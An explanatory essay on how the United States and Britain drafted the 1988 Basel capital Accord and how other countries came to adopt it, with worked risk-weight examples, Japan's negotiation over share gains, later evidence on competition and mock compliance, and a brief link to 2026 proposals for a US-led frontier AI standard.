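# How US financial supervisors came to set global rules, and what this implies for a US-led frontier AI standard

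## What financial supervisors do and what a global rule is

Most of the world's large banks work under a common rule on how much of their own money they must keep as a cushion against losses. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from twelve countries that meets in Basel, Switzerland, published the first version in July 1988 as *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, known as Basel I or the Accord. Its substance came largely from a deal that the United States and the United Kingdom had made in 1987. The Accord was not legally binding on governments, but over 100 countries had put it into effect by the late 1990s. Quillin points out in a study of the negotiations that no mechanism existed to enforce it and nobody had campaigned systematically for its spread.

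A rule that two countries drafted thus became part of banking regulation in most of the world without a treaty. How this happened is hard to understand without knowing what supervisors do and what the rule required banks to do.

### Bank supervisors and securities regulators

A supervisor is a public authority that licenses, inspects and sets rules for banks or securities firms. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* distinguishes regulation, which is writing the rules, from supervision in the narrow sense, in which examiners check that a bank follows the rules and judge whether it manages its risks well. Examiners need to use judgement because rules cannot cover every way a bank might lose money. For example, a bank may limit its lending to any one industry so that a slump there cannot make it fail. An examiner will check whether the limit exists and whether loan officers follow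 it.

Securities regulators, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversee the markets in shares and bonds. They decide what a company must disclose before it sells shares to the public, and they pursue fraud and insider dealing. Their concern differs from the bank supervisor's, because an investor who buys shares in a badly run company may lose everything without the regulator having failed, provided the company told the truth. The SEC leaves much of the daily policing to industry-run bodies. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, has used a computer program to compare suspicious trades with a list of 800,000 executives, lawyers, bankers and accountants. From 1992 to 1999 it sent an average of 176 cases a year to its own disciplinary panels.

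Securities regulators also have a worldwide body, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), founded in 1983 with a secretariat in Madrid. Its original members were all from the Americas. The regulators of France, Indonesia, Korea and the United Kingdom were the first from elsewhere to join, in 1984, according to the Polish supervisor KNF's *International organizations*. In 1998 IOSCO adopted general principles for securities regulation. Its members now oversee more than 90% of the world's securities markets. Its stated aims are to protect investors, keep markets fair, efficient and transparent, and address risks to the financial system as a whole.

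### Why banks hold capital, and how much

A bank mostly lends out other people's money. Its capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes, which the textbook chapter *Bank Regulation* also calls its net worth. If a bank has 100 of loans, funded by 92 of deposits and 8 from its shareholders, its capital is 8. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders lose 5 and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the remaining loans are worth 90, which is less than the 92 the bank owes depositors, and the bank is insolvent. People often confuse capital with reserves, which are cash the bank owns and keeps ready for withdrawals. Capital is a source of funds that the bank can lend out.

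Shareholders tend to want less capital than supervisors do, because the same profit on a smaller stake is a higher return. Capital had been shrinking relative to assets for decades. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, a chapter of financial history, traces the ratio of capital to total assets from 1940. The Swiss average halved by 1970, and the American one fell steadily from the 1960s and then steeply between 1971 and 1973. The United States and the United Kingdom introduced formal minimums in 1981, according to *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review for the Basel Committee.

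The Accord multiplied each of a bank's assets by a percentage that stood for its riskiness. The sum of the results is the bank's risk-weighted assets, and its capital ratio is its capital divided by that sum. Banks had to reach a minimum ratio of 8% by the end of 1992. A flat percentage of all assets would have been simpler, but a government bond would then have required as much capital as a loan to a property speculator, giving banks a reason to drop the bond.

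A bank with 100 in each of four kinds of asset illustrates most of the main weights. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) was a group of mostly rich countries in 1988.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of OECD governments | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Claims on banks in OECD countries | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
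| Loans to companies | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Total | 400 | | 170 |

Eight per cent of 170 is 13.6, so this bank needed 13.6 of capital to hold 400 of assets. At least half of that had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could be weaker forms of capital, such as general reserves against loan losses or long-term debt whose holders are repaid after other creditors in a bankruptcy. The bank would have needed 32 of capital if it had put all 400 into company loans, and none if it had put all 400 into OECD government bonds.

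If the 13.6 is all shareholders' equity and 5 of the company loans go bad, capital falls to 8.6, risk-weighted assets fall to 165, and the ratio drops to 5.2%. To get back to 8%, the bank can raise 4.6 from investors. It can also turn 57.5 of company loans into cash or government bonds, because 8.6 of capital supports only 107.5 of risk-weighted assets. A loss of 5 can therefore reduce credit to borrowers by more than ten times as much, which is why banks and finance ministries fight over the details of such rules.

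The weights were crude, and the Committee admitted to "broad-brush judgements" in setting them. A loan to the country's soundest manufacturer and a loan to one close to bankruptcy both carried a weight of 100%. The weights also affected countries that had no seat on the Committee. A two-year loan of 100 to a bank inside the OECD required 1.6 of capital, while the same loan to a bank outside it required 8.

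The text's two stated aims were to make the international banking system sounder and to reduce "competitive inequality" among international banks. A bank that must hold more capital has higher costs, so a supervisor who raises the minimum alone puts the home country's banks at a disadvantage abroad.

### The failures of 1974 and the Basel Committee

The Committee grew out of the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, which was only West Germany's 35th biggest bank. On 26 June 1974 the West German supervisor withdrew Herstatt's licence after it had lost heavily on currency trading. The order came after the close of business in Germany, while New York was still open. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in marks, and the dollars it owed them in New York never arrived.

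The aftermath did more damage than the loss itself. Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*, reconstructs it from the Bank of England's files. New York banks held back payments until they had seen money come in, and on two or three days the clearing of payments ran until one in the morning. On 1 July the New York clearing house let its members recall payments until the following morning, so nobody abroad could be sure of having been paid. London's clearing banks protested by telex that other centres would have to do the same. The merchant bank Schroders reported that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes. Economists call this a negative externality, in this case harm that one country's lax rules cause in another.

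Franklin National, a large American bank, had collapsed in May of the same year. In September the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, who met regularly at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, decided to set up a standing committee on banking supervision. It first met in February 1975 and has since met three or four times a year. Its members came from the Group of Ten, which had eleven countries (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, West Germany, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands), and from Luxembourg. Each country sent officials from its central bank and its supervisory authority. Membership has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to the committee.

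The Committee had no power over anyone, and no treaty backed its work. The governors considered an early-warning system for bank failures but settled for an informal exchange of information, according to The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past*. George Blunden of the Bank of England, the first chairman, described the main objective as helping to ensure "the solvency and liquidity of banks". The Committee's first product, in 1975, was a paper on how home and host countries should share the supervision of banks' foreign branches. Its members were officials who could promise to work for a rule at home but who, in some countries, needed a legislature to make it law. Under its charter, the Committee's "decisions do not have legal force", and it relies on its members' commitments.

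Informality also had a practical advantage. A treaty takes years to negotiate and ratify, and by then banks have developed new products. A dozen officials who know each other can revise a paper much faster, but the result depends on what each of them can put into effect at home.

### Four terms

An agreed rule of this kind is soft law, meaning that it does not legally bind any state and takes effect only when each country writes it into its own law. American banks had no duty to follow the 1988 Accord until 1989, when the four federal agencies that then supervised American banks and savings institutions completed their own *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*.

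Harmonisation is the process by which different countries' rules become alike, whether through willing imitation or imposition. In the 1970s the European Economic Community worked out its own scheme, with risk weights of 0, 20 and 100% and no minimum capital ratio. Its 1989 directives mostly followed the Accord instead, so a company loan had the same weight in Paris as in New York. The political scientist Beth Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, argues that most financial harmonisation in the 1980s and 1990s came more from unilateral decisions in the dominant financial centres than from mutual adjustment.

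Extraterritorial reach is the application of one country's law to conduct or firms outside its borders. In 1988 the US Congress told the Treasury to negotiate with foreign governments to have their banks record cash deposits above $10,000 and hand over information in drug investigations. If a foreign bank would not agree, the president could shut it out of the American clearing system, through which dollar payments pass. Unlike in Basel, a foreign bank faced a penalty under American law.

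Regulatory arbitrage means rearranging or moving business so that a rule costs less while the risk stays much the same. Under the Accord, for example, if a bank promised a company a credit line of 100 for more than a year, half of it counted as a loan, so the bank had to hold 4 of capital. If the line was for a year or less, none of it counted. A bank could therefore promise the money for 364 days, renew the promise every year, and hold no capital against it.

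### How large the two centres were

Few other international fields have one or two countries so far ahead of the rest. Most of the figures Simmons collected are from 1996 to 2000, so they better describe the years when the Accord was spreading than the years when the two governments drafted it.

The dollar was on one side of about 85% of all currency trades, though much of the trading took place in London. The US stock market made up nearly half the value of the world's stock markets. In 1999 the companies on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq were together worth $16.6 trillion, compared with $4.5 trillion in Tokyo and $3 trillion in London. Over 550 international banks had offices in London. The biggest foreign banks kept more assets in the United States and the United Kingdom than anywhere else, and the top 25 of them had $536 billion in the United States alone.

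That last sum was only about 5.6% of those banks' assets, and in theory a bank could have given it up, but it would also have given up its position in the currency used in most of the world's trades. American and British banks also accounted for nearly half of the payment messages among banks in the Group of Ten. The two countries' supervisors thus had legal authority over institutions and networks that every other country's banks needed.

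An American or a Briton also chaired the Basel Committee for 19 of its first 27 or so years, and no German, Swiss, French or Japanese official chaired it in that time.

A country in this position is a dominant financial centre, with a market so large that it can change its own rules without waiting for others. Simmons argues that the United States stood to lose more by giving up a rule it wanted at home than by trying to change everybody else's. Market size explains why the United States could move first, but it does not by itself explain why Indonesia or South Korea would follow, since strict rules in a large market can also drive business to places with looser ones.

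The question has returned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In July 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for a US-led international framework of standards in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). That month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers under the SEC's oversight (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Whether finance is a good precedent for either plan depends on why so many countries adopted rules they had not written and were free to ignore.

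## 1982 to 1988: how a US-UK agreement became the Basel Accord

The other members of the Basel Committee were the first governments to adopt a bank capital rule drafted in Washington and London. They had shown little interest in a common minimum for years, then agreed to one within eighteen months. The events that changed their minds began with American banks' loans to Latin America.

### The price of IMF money

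In 1982 Mexico could no longer pay its foreign debts, and Argentina and Brazil soon had the same trouble. Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* puts the nine largest American banks' loans to these three countries at 140% of the banks' capital. A loss of about 71 cents on the dollar on those loans alone would have wiped out that capital.

The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend the debtor countries enough to keep paying. To do this, the IMF needed 47% more money, including $8.4 billion from the United States, which only Congress could approve. According to *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011), the chairman of the House Banking Committee remarked in December 1982 that "an international bailout for adventurous U.S. bankers" would not be popular while small firms were going bankrupt by the thousand. But refusing the money risked a deeper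 slump in countries that bought American exports. Congress therefore approved the money and demanded tighter supervision of the banks in return.

The supervisors did not want much tightening. Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that extra capital charges would weaken American banks against foreign rivals, and the agencies offered a five-point plan with no formal capital standard. The banks rejected even that. They also successfully challenged the agencies' power to set capital levels under existing law. This backfired by persuading Congress to write the power into a statute.

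The International Lending Supervision Act, whose text is preserved in the United States Code's *International Lending Supervision* (2016), became law on 30 November 1983. It required each federal banking agency to set minimum levels of capital and allowed it to set a separate level for a particular bank. If a bank fell short, the agency could treat the shortfall as an unsafe practice and order the bank to follow a plan for getting back above the minimum. The section on capital also required the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to encourage governments and supervisors in other major banking countries to maintain and, where appropriate, strengthen the capital of banks that lent abroad.

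Under the Act, the agencies had to set minimum capital levels whether or not other countries followed, and they only had to try to get other countries to do so. Oatley writes that Congress linked higher requirements at home to the completion of an international agreement, but the Act contains no such condition. The agencies made that link themselves a few years later, when they held back a new rule until other countries had joined.

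American bankers complained that Japanese banks could undercut them because they held less capital. Kapstein (1989) illustrates the argument in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* with two banks that each have $100 of assets, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If both sets of shareholders want a 50% return, the first bank has to earn $2.50 on its assets and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. By the mid-1980s Japanese banks did more than a third of the world's international lending.

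The example leaves out the banks' borrowing costs. Depositors and bondholders normally want a higher return from a bank with little capital, which cancels some of its advantage, unless they expect the government to rescue it. In Japan they had good reason to expect a rescue, since the Ministry of Finance had a policy of not letting any bank go bankrupt.

### From Basel to London

Volcker took his plans to the Basel Committee in March 1984. They were "greeted with a yawn", according to an insider Kapstein interviewed. The Committee had already tried to compare its members' capital rules, and had satisfied everyone by listing six tiers of capital and seven classes of asset, so that no country had to change anything. The European Community was also working on its own scheme, and several members saw no need for a formal minimum.

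In January 1986 the three US agencies that supervised banks proposed a risk-weighted measure on their own. These were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks. The banks replied that the rule would put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors that were not subject to it (Lichtenstein, 1988, *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*). The agencies chose to look for one country that already had a similar rule and widen the agreement from there, rather than go ahead anyway or keep talking in Basel.

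Britain was the obvious partner because the Bank of England already used risk weights and the American system borrowed from the British one. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura 2005), a study of Japan's part in the Accord, describes the Bank's own reasons for an agreement. The Bank was reforming the City of London in 1986 and wanted a way to deal with banks' growing off-balance-sheet business. It also disliked the standard emerging in the European Community, and thinly capitalised Japanese banks were putting London's banks under pressure.

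Brian Quinn of the Bank of England and William Taylor of the Federal Reserve began talks in the autumn of 1986 and finished by January 1987. The hard part was deciding what counted as capital. The Americans accepted certain convertible bonds that the British did not, and the British accepted some perpetual preferred shares that the Americans did not. Quinn and Taylor put the disputed items into a second class of capital, which a bank could count only up to a limit. The same solution later made the agreement in Basel possible.

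### What the Agreed Proposal contained

The Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC and Bank of England published the *Agreed Proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* on 8 January 1987. The short technical paper centres on a ratio of "primary capital" to risk-weighted assets. Primary capital meant funds that could absorb losses while the bank stayed open. Ordinary shares, retained profits and general reserves against losses counted in full. Long-dated or perpetual preferred shares and perpetual debt counted only up to half the total of those funds, after subtracting intangible assets such as goodwill. A bank with $100 million of funds that counted in full and $10 million of intangibles could therefore count at most $45 million of preferred shares and perpetual debt.

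The four authorities left unrealized gains on shares out of primary capital, which mattered a great deal in Tokyo. A bank has such a gain when shares it holds have risen in price since it bought them, and the gain does not appear in its accounts until it sells. The authorities said that such gains on long-term investments strengthened a bank "to some extent" but fell clearly short of primary capital. They would consider these gains only afterwards, in a broader review of the bank's condition.

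There were five risk weights: 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100%. For promises and guarantees that did not appear on the balance sheet, the bank multiplied the amount by a conversion factor before applying the weight. A guarantee of a company's debt counted in full, since the bank had to pay if the company failed. A commercial letter of credit, which finances a shipment of goods, counted at 50%. A promise to lend counted at 10% if it ran for a year or less, 25% if it ran for up to five years and 50% beyond that. The authorities published a method for currency and interest rate contracts later, in March.

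The two countries had similar systems but still did not agree on everything. The British kept a zero weight for government-guaranteed export and shipbuilding loans, while the Americans weighted comparable loans at 25%. Britain gave its local councils a weight of 25%, while the US gave its states and cities 50%. The OCC and the FDIC objected in a footnote to the US weighting of government bonds. The agreement also set no minimum capital ratio. The authorities said only that they intended to agree on one and publish it, and to set a higher, confidential ratio for most banks.

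Most of the weights changed over the next eighteen months, all in the same direction. The table compares the Agreed Proposal with the Basel Committee's draft of December 1987 and the final Accord.

| Asset | January 1987 | December 1987 | July 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own government's bonds, over one year | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Another OECD government's bonds | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two-year loan to a bank at home | 100% | 20% | 20% |
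| Two-year loan to a bank in another OECD country | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Home mortgage | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Loan to a company | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bank in the earlier example, with 100 each in its own government's bonds, claims on other banks, mortgages and company loans, had risk-weighted assets of 170 under the Accord. Under the January 1987 weights it would have had 250, even if all its claims on other banks were short-term.

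### The choice for Japan, West Germany and France

The Agreed Proposal would have applied to all banks that the two countries supervised, and its stated aim was convergence "among countries with major banking centers". It had no clause excluding foreign banks, but every large bank needed offices in New York and London, which were under US and British supervision. Foreign bankers took the proposal as a warning, and some American conduct encouraged that reading. Blom reports that the United States held up licences for several Japanese banks, while American and British officials made statements urging Japan to conform. Japanese bankers told their ministry that exclusion from New York and London would be a disaster for their international business.

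Until January 1987, a government that disliked a common minimum could do nothing, and its banks would keep their own definition of capital and their offices abroad. After that, it risked having supervisors in New York and London judge its banks by a definition it had not helped write. Joining the talks gave it a chance to change that definition. This mattered most to Japan, whose banks would have looked worst under the Anglo-American formula. France wanted the reserves its banks had built up to count toward capital. West Germany preferred a strict definition and wanted to stop the others from loosening it. The Committee decided to negotiate in January, and in April it took the US-UK text as the starting point.

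The warning was weaker than it looked from Tokyo. Lichtenstein noted in March 1988 that the American agencies published draft regulations but delayed final action until more countries joined. They accepted that the rule would be hard to apply to American banks while Japan and most European countries stayed out. If Japan had refused, the United States would have had to choose between putting its own banks at a disadvantage and dropping the plan, and it is unclear which it would have chosen.

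### How Japan got its 45%

Tamura gives a month-by-month account of Japan's negotiators, who worked for the Ministry of Finance. In November 1986, before the US-UK deal was public, the president of the New York Federal Reserve asked the ministry to send officials to New York. Over dinner in early December, he told them a deal was coming and asked whether Japan would take part, but they went home without giving an answer.

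Japanese banks held large blocks of shares in other Japanese companies, often bought decades earlier at a fraction of the current price. They wanted to count 70% of the gains on unsold shares as capital, as Japan's guidelines already allowed. At the April meeting in Basel, the Japanese delegates were alone in supporting this. The Americans and the British answered that share prices were too volatile, and the Germans opposed any widening of the definition of capital.

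The position shifted in June, when Taylor led a delegation to Japan. The ministry had worked out the ratios of the three countries' large banks on the US-UK formula. British banks came out highest, American banks in the middle and Japanese banks far behind. Then it showed the ratings that Moody's, an American credit rating agency, gave the same banks. Nine Japanese banks had the top grade. Among the large American banks only J.P. Morgan did, and BankAmerica's rating was below investment grade. A formula that put these Japanese banks far below American banks, most of which had poorer ratings, was hard to defend, and the Americans indicated that some part of the gains would count. (The ratings partly reflected the belief that Tokyo would rescue any bank, so they were weaker evidence of sound management than the ministry made out.)

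Later that month, in Brussels, the Committee settled on two tiers of capital, and Japan accepted the project in principle. In August the Japanese bankers' association gave up on 70%. "We can't accept zero, but we are flexible", it said. On 13 September the three countries met in London and agreed on 45%. The figure came from Japanese tax law. A bank that sold its shares would have paid 50 to 60% of the gain in tax, leaving about 45% to cover losses.

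Japan also gained on two smaller points. It had argued that loans secured on property were safer than unsecured ones, and the reduced risk weight for home mortgages gave it part of what it wanted. Japanese banks owned shares in each other, which inflated their capital. The Committee let each country decide whether to subtract these holdings from capital, and in April 1988 the ministry chose to do so only where banks had arranged them to boost their ratios.

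### The terms of December 1987 and July 1988

Once the three largest banking countries had agreed, the others had limited room to negotiate. A vice-president of the Swiss National Bank complained that such methods could damage the willingness to cooperate in the long run. The Committee published a draft in December 1987, took comments for six months, and issued the Accord in July 1988 with few changes.

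The Committee chose the 8% that banks had to reach by the end of 1992 without basing it on a calculation. Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, who chaired the Committee, said it had set the figure "by the seat of the pants". The figure was about what the better-capitalised banks already held, and the Japanese had expected one between 7% and 9%.

Most of the bargaining in the last stage concerned the two tiers of capital. The first tier was core capital, which had to make up at least half of the total. The Committee put whatever its members could not agree on in the second tier, including Japanese banks' gains on shares they held and the general loan-loss reserves that French banks had built up after the debt crisis. Those reserves counted only up to 1.25% of risk-weighted assets, or temporarily 2%. An annex names the types of security from Canada, France, West Germany, the United Kingdom and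 the United States that also qualified.

West Germany got a strict first tier of capital, though not a strict definition overall. General reserves, which had counted in full as primary capital in the US-UK paper, were excluded from the first tier. The December draft had given loans of more than a year a weight of 20% if they were made to a domestic bank and 100% if they were made to a foreign one. France also won a change here, and the final text gave all banks in OECD countries a weight of 20%. The United States got perpetual preferred shares with no right to make up missed dividends included in the first tier.

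This made the Accord acceptable to twelve countries, but it also made the 8% capital ratio mean different things in different countries. Two banks could report the same ratio when half of one's capital was paper gains on Tokyo stocks and half of the other's was long-term debt and loan-loss reserves.

### Stability or redistribution

Political scientists disagree about what the Accord was for. Kapstein starts from what he calls the regulator's dilemma: supervisors want safe banks, but governments also want banks that win international business. A country that demands more capital alone loses business to countries that demand less, so each country is tempted to loosen its rules. A common minimum removes that temptation and makes the system safer for every country. Kapstein credits the agreement to market pressure, growing shared knowledge about the risks, and leadership by the United States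 and Britain.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the Accord offered no joint gains. In their account, American voters resented the bailout and wanted tougher rules, while the banks resented the cost. Politicians could satisfy both with an international rule that fell hardest on Japanese banks and moved income from them to American banks. Other countries agreed only after the United States used its market power to rule out the status quo.

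The early events fit Oatley and Nabors's account better than one based on shared knowledge. The American demand came out of a fight in Congress over IMF money, and the instruction to press other countries was part of the settlement. The debt crisis had shown every supervisor the danger of thin capital by 1982, yet the Committee was not interested in 1984. If shared knowledge had been enough, the Committee could have acted then, but it moved in the same month that the United States and Britain published a deal without it.

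Events after January 1987 fit less well with the view that the United States imposed the rule to hurt its rivals. Within five months it had conceded the principle on share gains, and a country trying to hurt a rival does not usually give up the clause that hurts most. Most of the risk weights fell as well. West Germany wanted a stricter rule, so it is hard to count as a victim. Blom adds that officials interviewed in the 1990s contradicted the claim that the United States had pushed costs onto its competitors.

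Japan's motives are the most disputed point. Tamura argues that the Ministry of Finance wanted more capital in Japanese banks and used foreign pressure (*gaiatsu*) to get it. Its 1986 guidance had achieved little. During the talks it selectively leaked information and warned bankers that the terms might be severe, which encouraged them to raise capital early. In August 1987 it announced plans to extend risk weights from banks' foreign assets to all their assets. Blom, drawing on work by the political scientist Chey, reports by contrast that the ministry saw no need for higher capital and joined the talks because of the delayed licences. The 70% rule supports Blom, since it had let banks look compliant without raising capital. Tamura also grants that the 1987 tightening helped Japan's negotiators in Basel, so it doesn't clearly show what the ministry would have done unprompted.

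On balance, American power explains why the talks started and why the other countries joined when they did, but not the terms. The terms reflect years of technical work in the Committee and what Japan, France and West Germany could get in exchange for signing. American banks wanted redistribution in their favor, and researchers have tried to measure whether they got it.

### Whether the Accord levelled competition

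If investors expect a rule to cost a bank money, the bank's shares should fall relative to the market when news of the rule arrives. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, used this to test which countries' banks gained from the Accord. Shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63%, and the effect on shareholders elsewhere was not statistically significant. Wagster concludes that the Accord left in place the pricing advantage of Japanese banks, which American banks had asked to have removed.

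The result is strong evidence against the idea that the Accord moved income from Japan to the United States. American politicians could still have intended that transfer, as Oatley and Nabors argue. There is also reason for caution about the number itself, because share prices reflect what investors believed. In the late 1980s, investors in Tokyo were at the height of a bubble and believed that the gains on the banks' shareholdings would keep growing.

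An earlier event study, *The wealth effects of the risk-based capital requirement in banking* (1990), found that shares in a sample of large banks generally fell when the Committee announced that it intended to introduce the rule. Banks with too little capital under the new rule lost the most. A third study, *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord* (Wagster, Kolari and Cooper, 1996), examined whether countries had used the choices that the Accord left open to favour their own banks. It found that announcements of these choices moved share prices but, taken together, did not systematically help or harm any country's banks.

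*In Search of a Level Playing Field* (Scott and Iwahara, 1995) compared how the Accord worked in law and practice in Japan and the United States. It too concluded that the Accord had not significantly levelled competition, and it blamed differences that a capital ratio cannot remove: government safety nets, accounting and tax rules, and approaches to regulation. For example, if lenders believe that the government will save a bank, they will lend to it at low interest rates whether its capital ratio is 4% or 8%. A bank without that expected support has to pay interest that reflects its risks, and raising both banks to 8% leaves that difference in place.

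The Japanese advantage did shrink after 1990, but the cause was the fall of the Tokyo stock market. Suppose a bank had paid 20 for shares that were now worth 120. Its gain was 100, and 45 of that counted as capital, provided the bank had enough core capital to match. If the price halved to 60, the gain fell to 40, and only 18 of it counted. The bank had lost 27 of capital, enough to support 337.5 of company lending at the 8% requirement, even if none of its loans had gone bad.

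The Nikkei index of Japanese shares was near 39,000 at the end of 1989 and around 19,000 for much of the early 1990s. Tamura cites July 1991 estimates by Salomon Brothers, an American investment bank, of the capital ratios of eleven large Japanese banks. The estimated average was 8.39% with the Nikkei at 24,500 and 7.40% with it at 18,500. At the lower level, only Hokkaido Takushoku, which collapsed in 1997, was above 8%.

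In *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, Ito and Sasaki found that from 1990 to 1993, Japanese banks with lower capital ratios tended to issue more subordinated debt, which counted as second-tier capital, and to cut lending. The concession that Japan had fought hardest for thus tied its banks' ability to lend to the stock market. The government's later remedy was the 1998 Land Revaluation Law, which Allen and Chakraborty (2007), in *Revisiting the Level Playing Field*, describe as an infusion of regulatory capital and a divergence from the international requirements.

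## 1988 to the present: how countries that did not write the Basel rules adopted them

The twelve countries that negotiated the 1988 Accord wrote it for their own large international banks. But by 1994, according to Simmons, all 129 countries in a survey by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) had some capital requirement for banks, and 92% reported a risk-weighted approach similar to Basel's. Supervisors were describing their own rules, and Simmons acknowledges that the figures may be exaggerated.

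In the same survey, only 23% of countries required banks to hold capital against market risk, the risk that the bonds, shares or currencies a bank trades will fall in price. But 85% of those outside the Group of Ten said they would adopt the Committee's new rule on it. More than twenty years later, *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) found such a requirement in 73 of 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee.

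### How the Accord spread

Banks lend heavily to each other, but a lender in London cannot inspect the loan book of a bank in Bangkok. A capital ratio calculated by a common formula lets lenders and credit rating agencies compare banks. Once banks in the big financial centres published such a ratio, a bank without one looked suspicious. Bernard Fraser, governor of the central bank of Australia, which then had no seat on the Basel Committee, said in 1995 that banks in countries that did not follow risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions".

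This pressure falls on banks that borrow abroad, so it does not explain why so many governments also applied the rule to small domestic banks. Hohl and colleagues suggest that they did so because it was easy. The early Basel rules covered only capital, their basic methods were simple, and a supervisor who applied them to every bank got a single rulebook and some international recognition.

Banks that wanted to expand abroad also had reason to favour the rule. A bank from a small country needs permission to open a branch in a major centre, and the supervisors there may know little about how its home country regulates banks. Jones and Zeitz list access to Committee members' markets among the gains from adoption. They also mention protection from blame, since a supervisor who followed international practice is harder to fault after a crisis.

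In much of Europe, governments had to adopt the Basel rules because European Union law required it. The EU based its Capital Adequacy Directive, which took effect in January 1996, on the Committee's guidelines, and countries that joined the EU took on the rules as part of membership. EU directives cover all banks, though the Committee had only big international ones in mind. In 2018, 23 of the 33 European jurisdictions that Hohl and colleagues surveyed followed EU law on bank capital.

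The BIS spread the rules through conferences and technical courses, which it ran with regional groups of central banks. In 1998, the BIS and the Committee set up the Financial Stability Institute to help supervisors around the world. The IMF and the World Bank also gave training and technical help. From 1999 they jointly assessed countries' financial sectors and graded supervision against the Basel Core Principles, a list of basic requirements for supervisors that the Committee had published in 1997.

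Simmons concludes that market pressure did far more than organised political pressure to spread the capital rules. Chey disputes this in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?* (2007), using the cases of South Korea and Taiwan. Ho's *Compliance and International Soft Law* (2002), a statistical study of 107 countries, finds that market forces only partly explain adoption and that democracies were consistently more likely to adopt the rules.

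### Indonesia, Korea and Thailand after 1997

During the Asian financial crisis, governments adopted Basel ratios as part of IMF emergency loan programmes. Thailand ran short of dollars to defend its currency in July 1997, and within months the crisis reached Indonesia and South Korea. Banks and companies in all three countries had short-term dollar debts, which grew in local money as the currencies fell. All three governments turned to the IMF for loans.

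Simmons found Basel standards in every discussion of economic plans between the IMF and the Asian countries seeking its help, even though the IMF did not count bank regulation among its "core responsibilities". The promises were specific:

- Indonesia said that all its banks would reach a capital ratio of 4% by the end of 1998, 8% by the end of 1999 and 10% by the end of 2000. Its central bank could penalise those that fell short.
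- Thailand set a ratio of 8.5% for every bank that survived.
- Korea promised to bring its supervision up to Basel principles and put trillions of won into its banks with the Basel ratios in mind.

Two of these targets were stricter than the Accord's 8%, even though the banks had just lost much of their capital. The Indonesian government's plan for reaching 8% would cost an estimated 15% of a year's national income, or slightly less, including the repayment of emergency loans from the central bank. The government expected to get much of the money back by selling the banks later. Simmons argues that explicit targets were essential to make the reforms credible. A government whose banks had just failed needed a figure that foreign lenders recognised.

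Enforcement varied. Korea closed five banks in June 1998 that fell short of the 8% capital minimum, while Indonesia postponed its deadline for meeting it to the end of 2001. It is harder to judge whether banks reported their ratios accurately.

### Mock compliance

A bank's capital ratio depends on how it values its loans, which its supervisor can strongly influence. Suppose a bank has 1,000 of company loans and 80 of capital, a ratio of 8%. Borrowers stop paying on 100 of the loans, and the bank can expect to recover half. If the supervisor makes the bank recognise the loss of 50 at once, its capital falls to 30 and its ratio to 3.2%. If the supervisor lets the bank spread the loss over five years, the bank reports 7.1% in the first year. If the supervisor agrees to treat the loans as sound, the bank still reports 8%. The regulation is the same in all three cases, so a foreign investor cannot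 tell from reading it which one applies.

The political scientist Andrew Walter uses the term "mock compliance" for adopting an international standard on paper without enforcing it. His book *Governing Finance* studies Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, which were under intense pressure after the crisis to adopt Western practices in supervision, disclosure and company law. All four ended up with some degree of mock compliance. Walter argues that real compliance would have been very expensive for private firms, and therefore politically difficult, partly because the crisis was so deep and partly because families owned many of the firms. When a bank recognises a bad loan, it has to collect what it can, and a family that owns the borrower may lose the company.

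Ho found that countries that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to implement the Accord, even though a crisis shows why banks need capital. Part of the explanation is that a crisis also leaves banks with less capital, which makes strict enforcement harder.

Mock compliance also occurred in Japan, which had taken part in negotiating the rules. *The Politics of Global Diffusion of the Basel Capital Accord* describes banks' compliance with the Accord in Japan, Korea and Taiwan as often cosmetic.

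### Basel II and Basel III outside the Committee

The Committee replaced the Accord in 2004 with Basel II, which let some banks calculate their risks with their own models. Basel III, which followed from 2010, required better capital and added rules on liquidity (how much cash a bank can raise quickly). Countries outside the Committee soon announced plans to adopt Basel II. The Financial Stability Institute (2006) surveyed 115 jurisdictions, received 98 replies, and reported that 95 countries planned to implement it. GlobalCapital's *Basel II Implementation 'Widespread', FSI Survey Finds* later reported that 112 countries had implemented Basel II or planned to.

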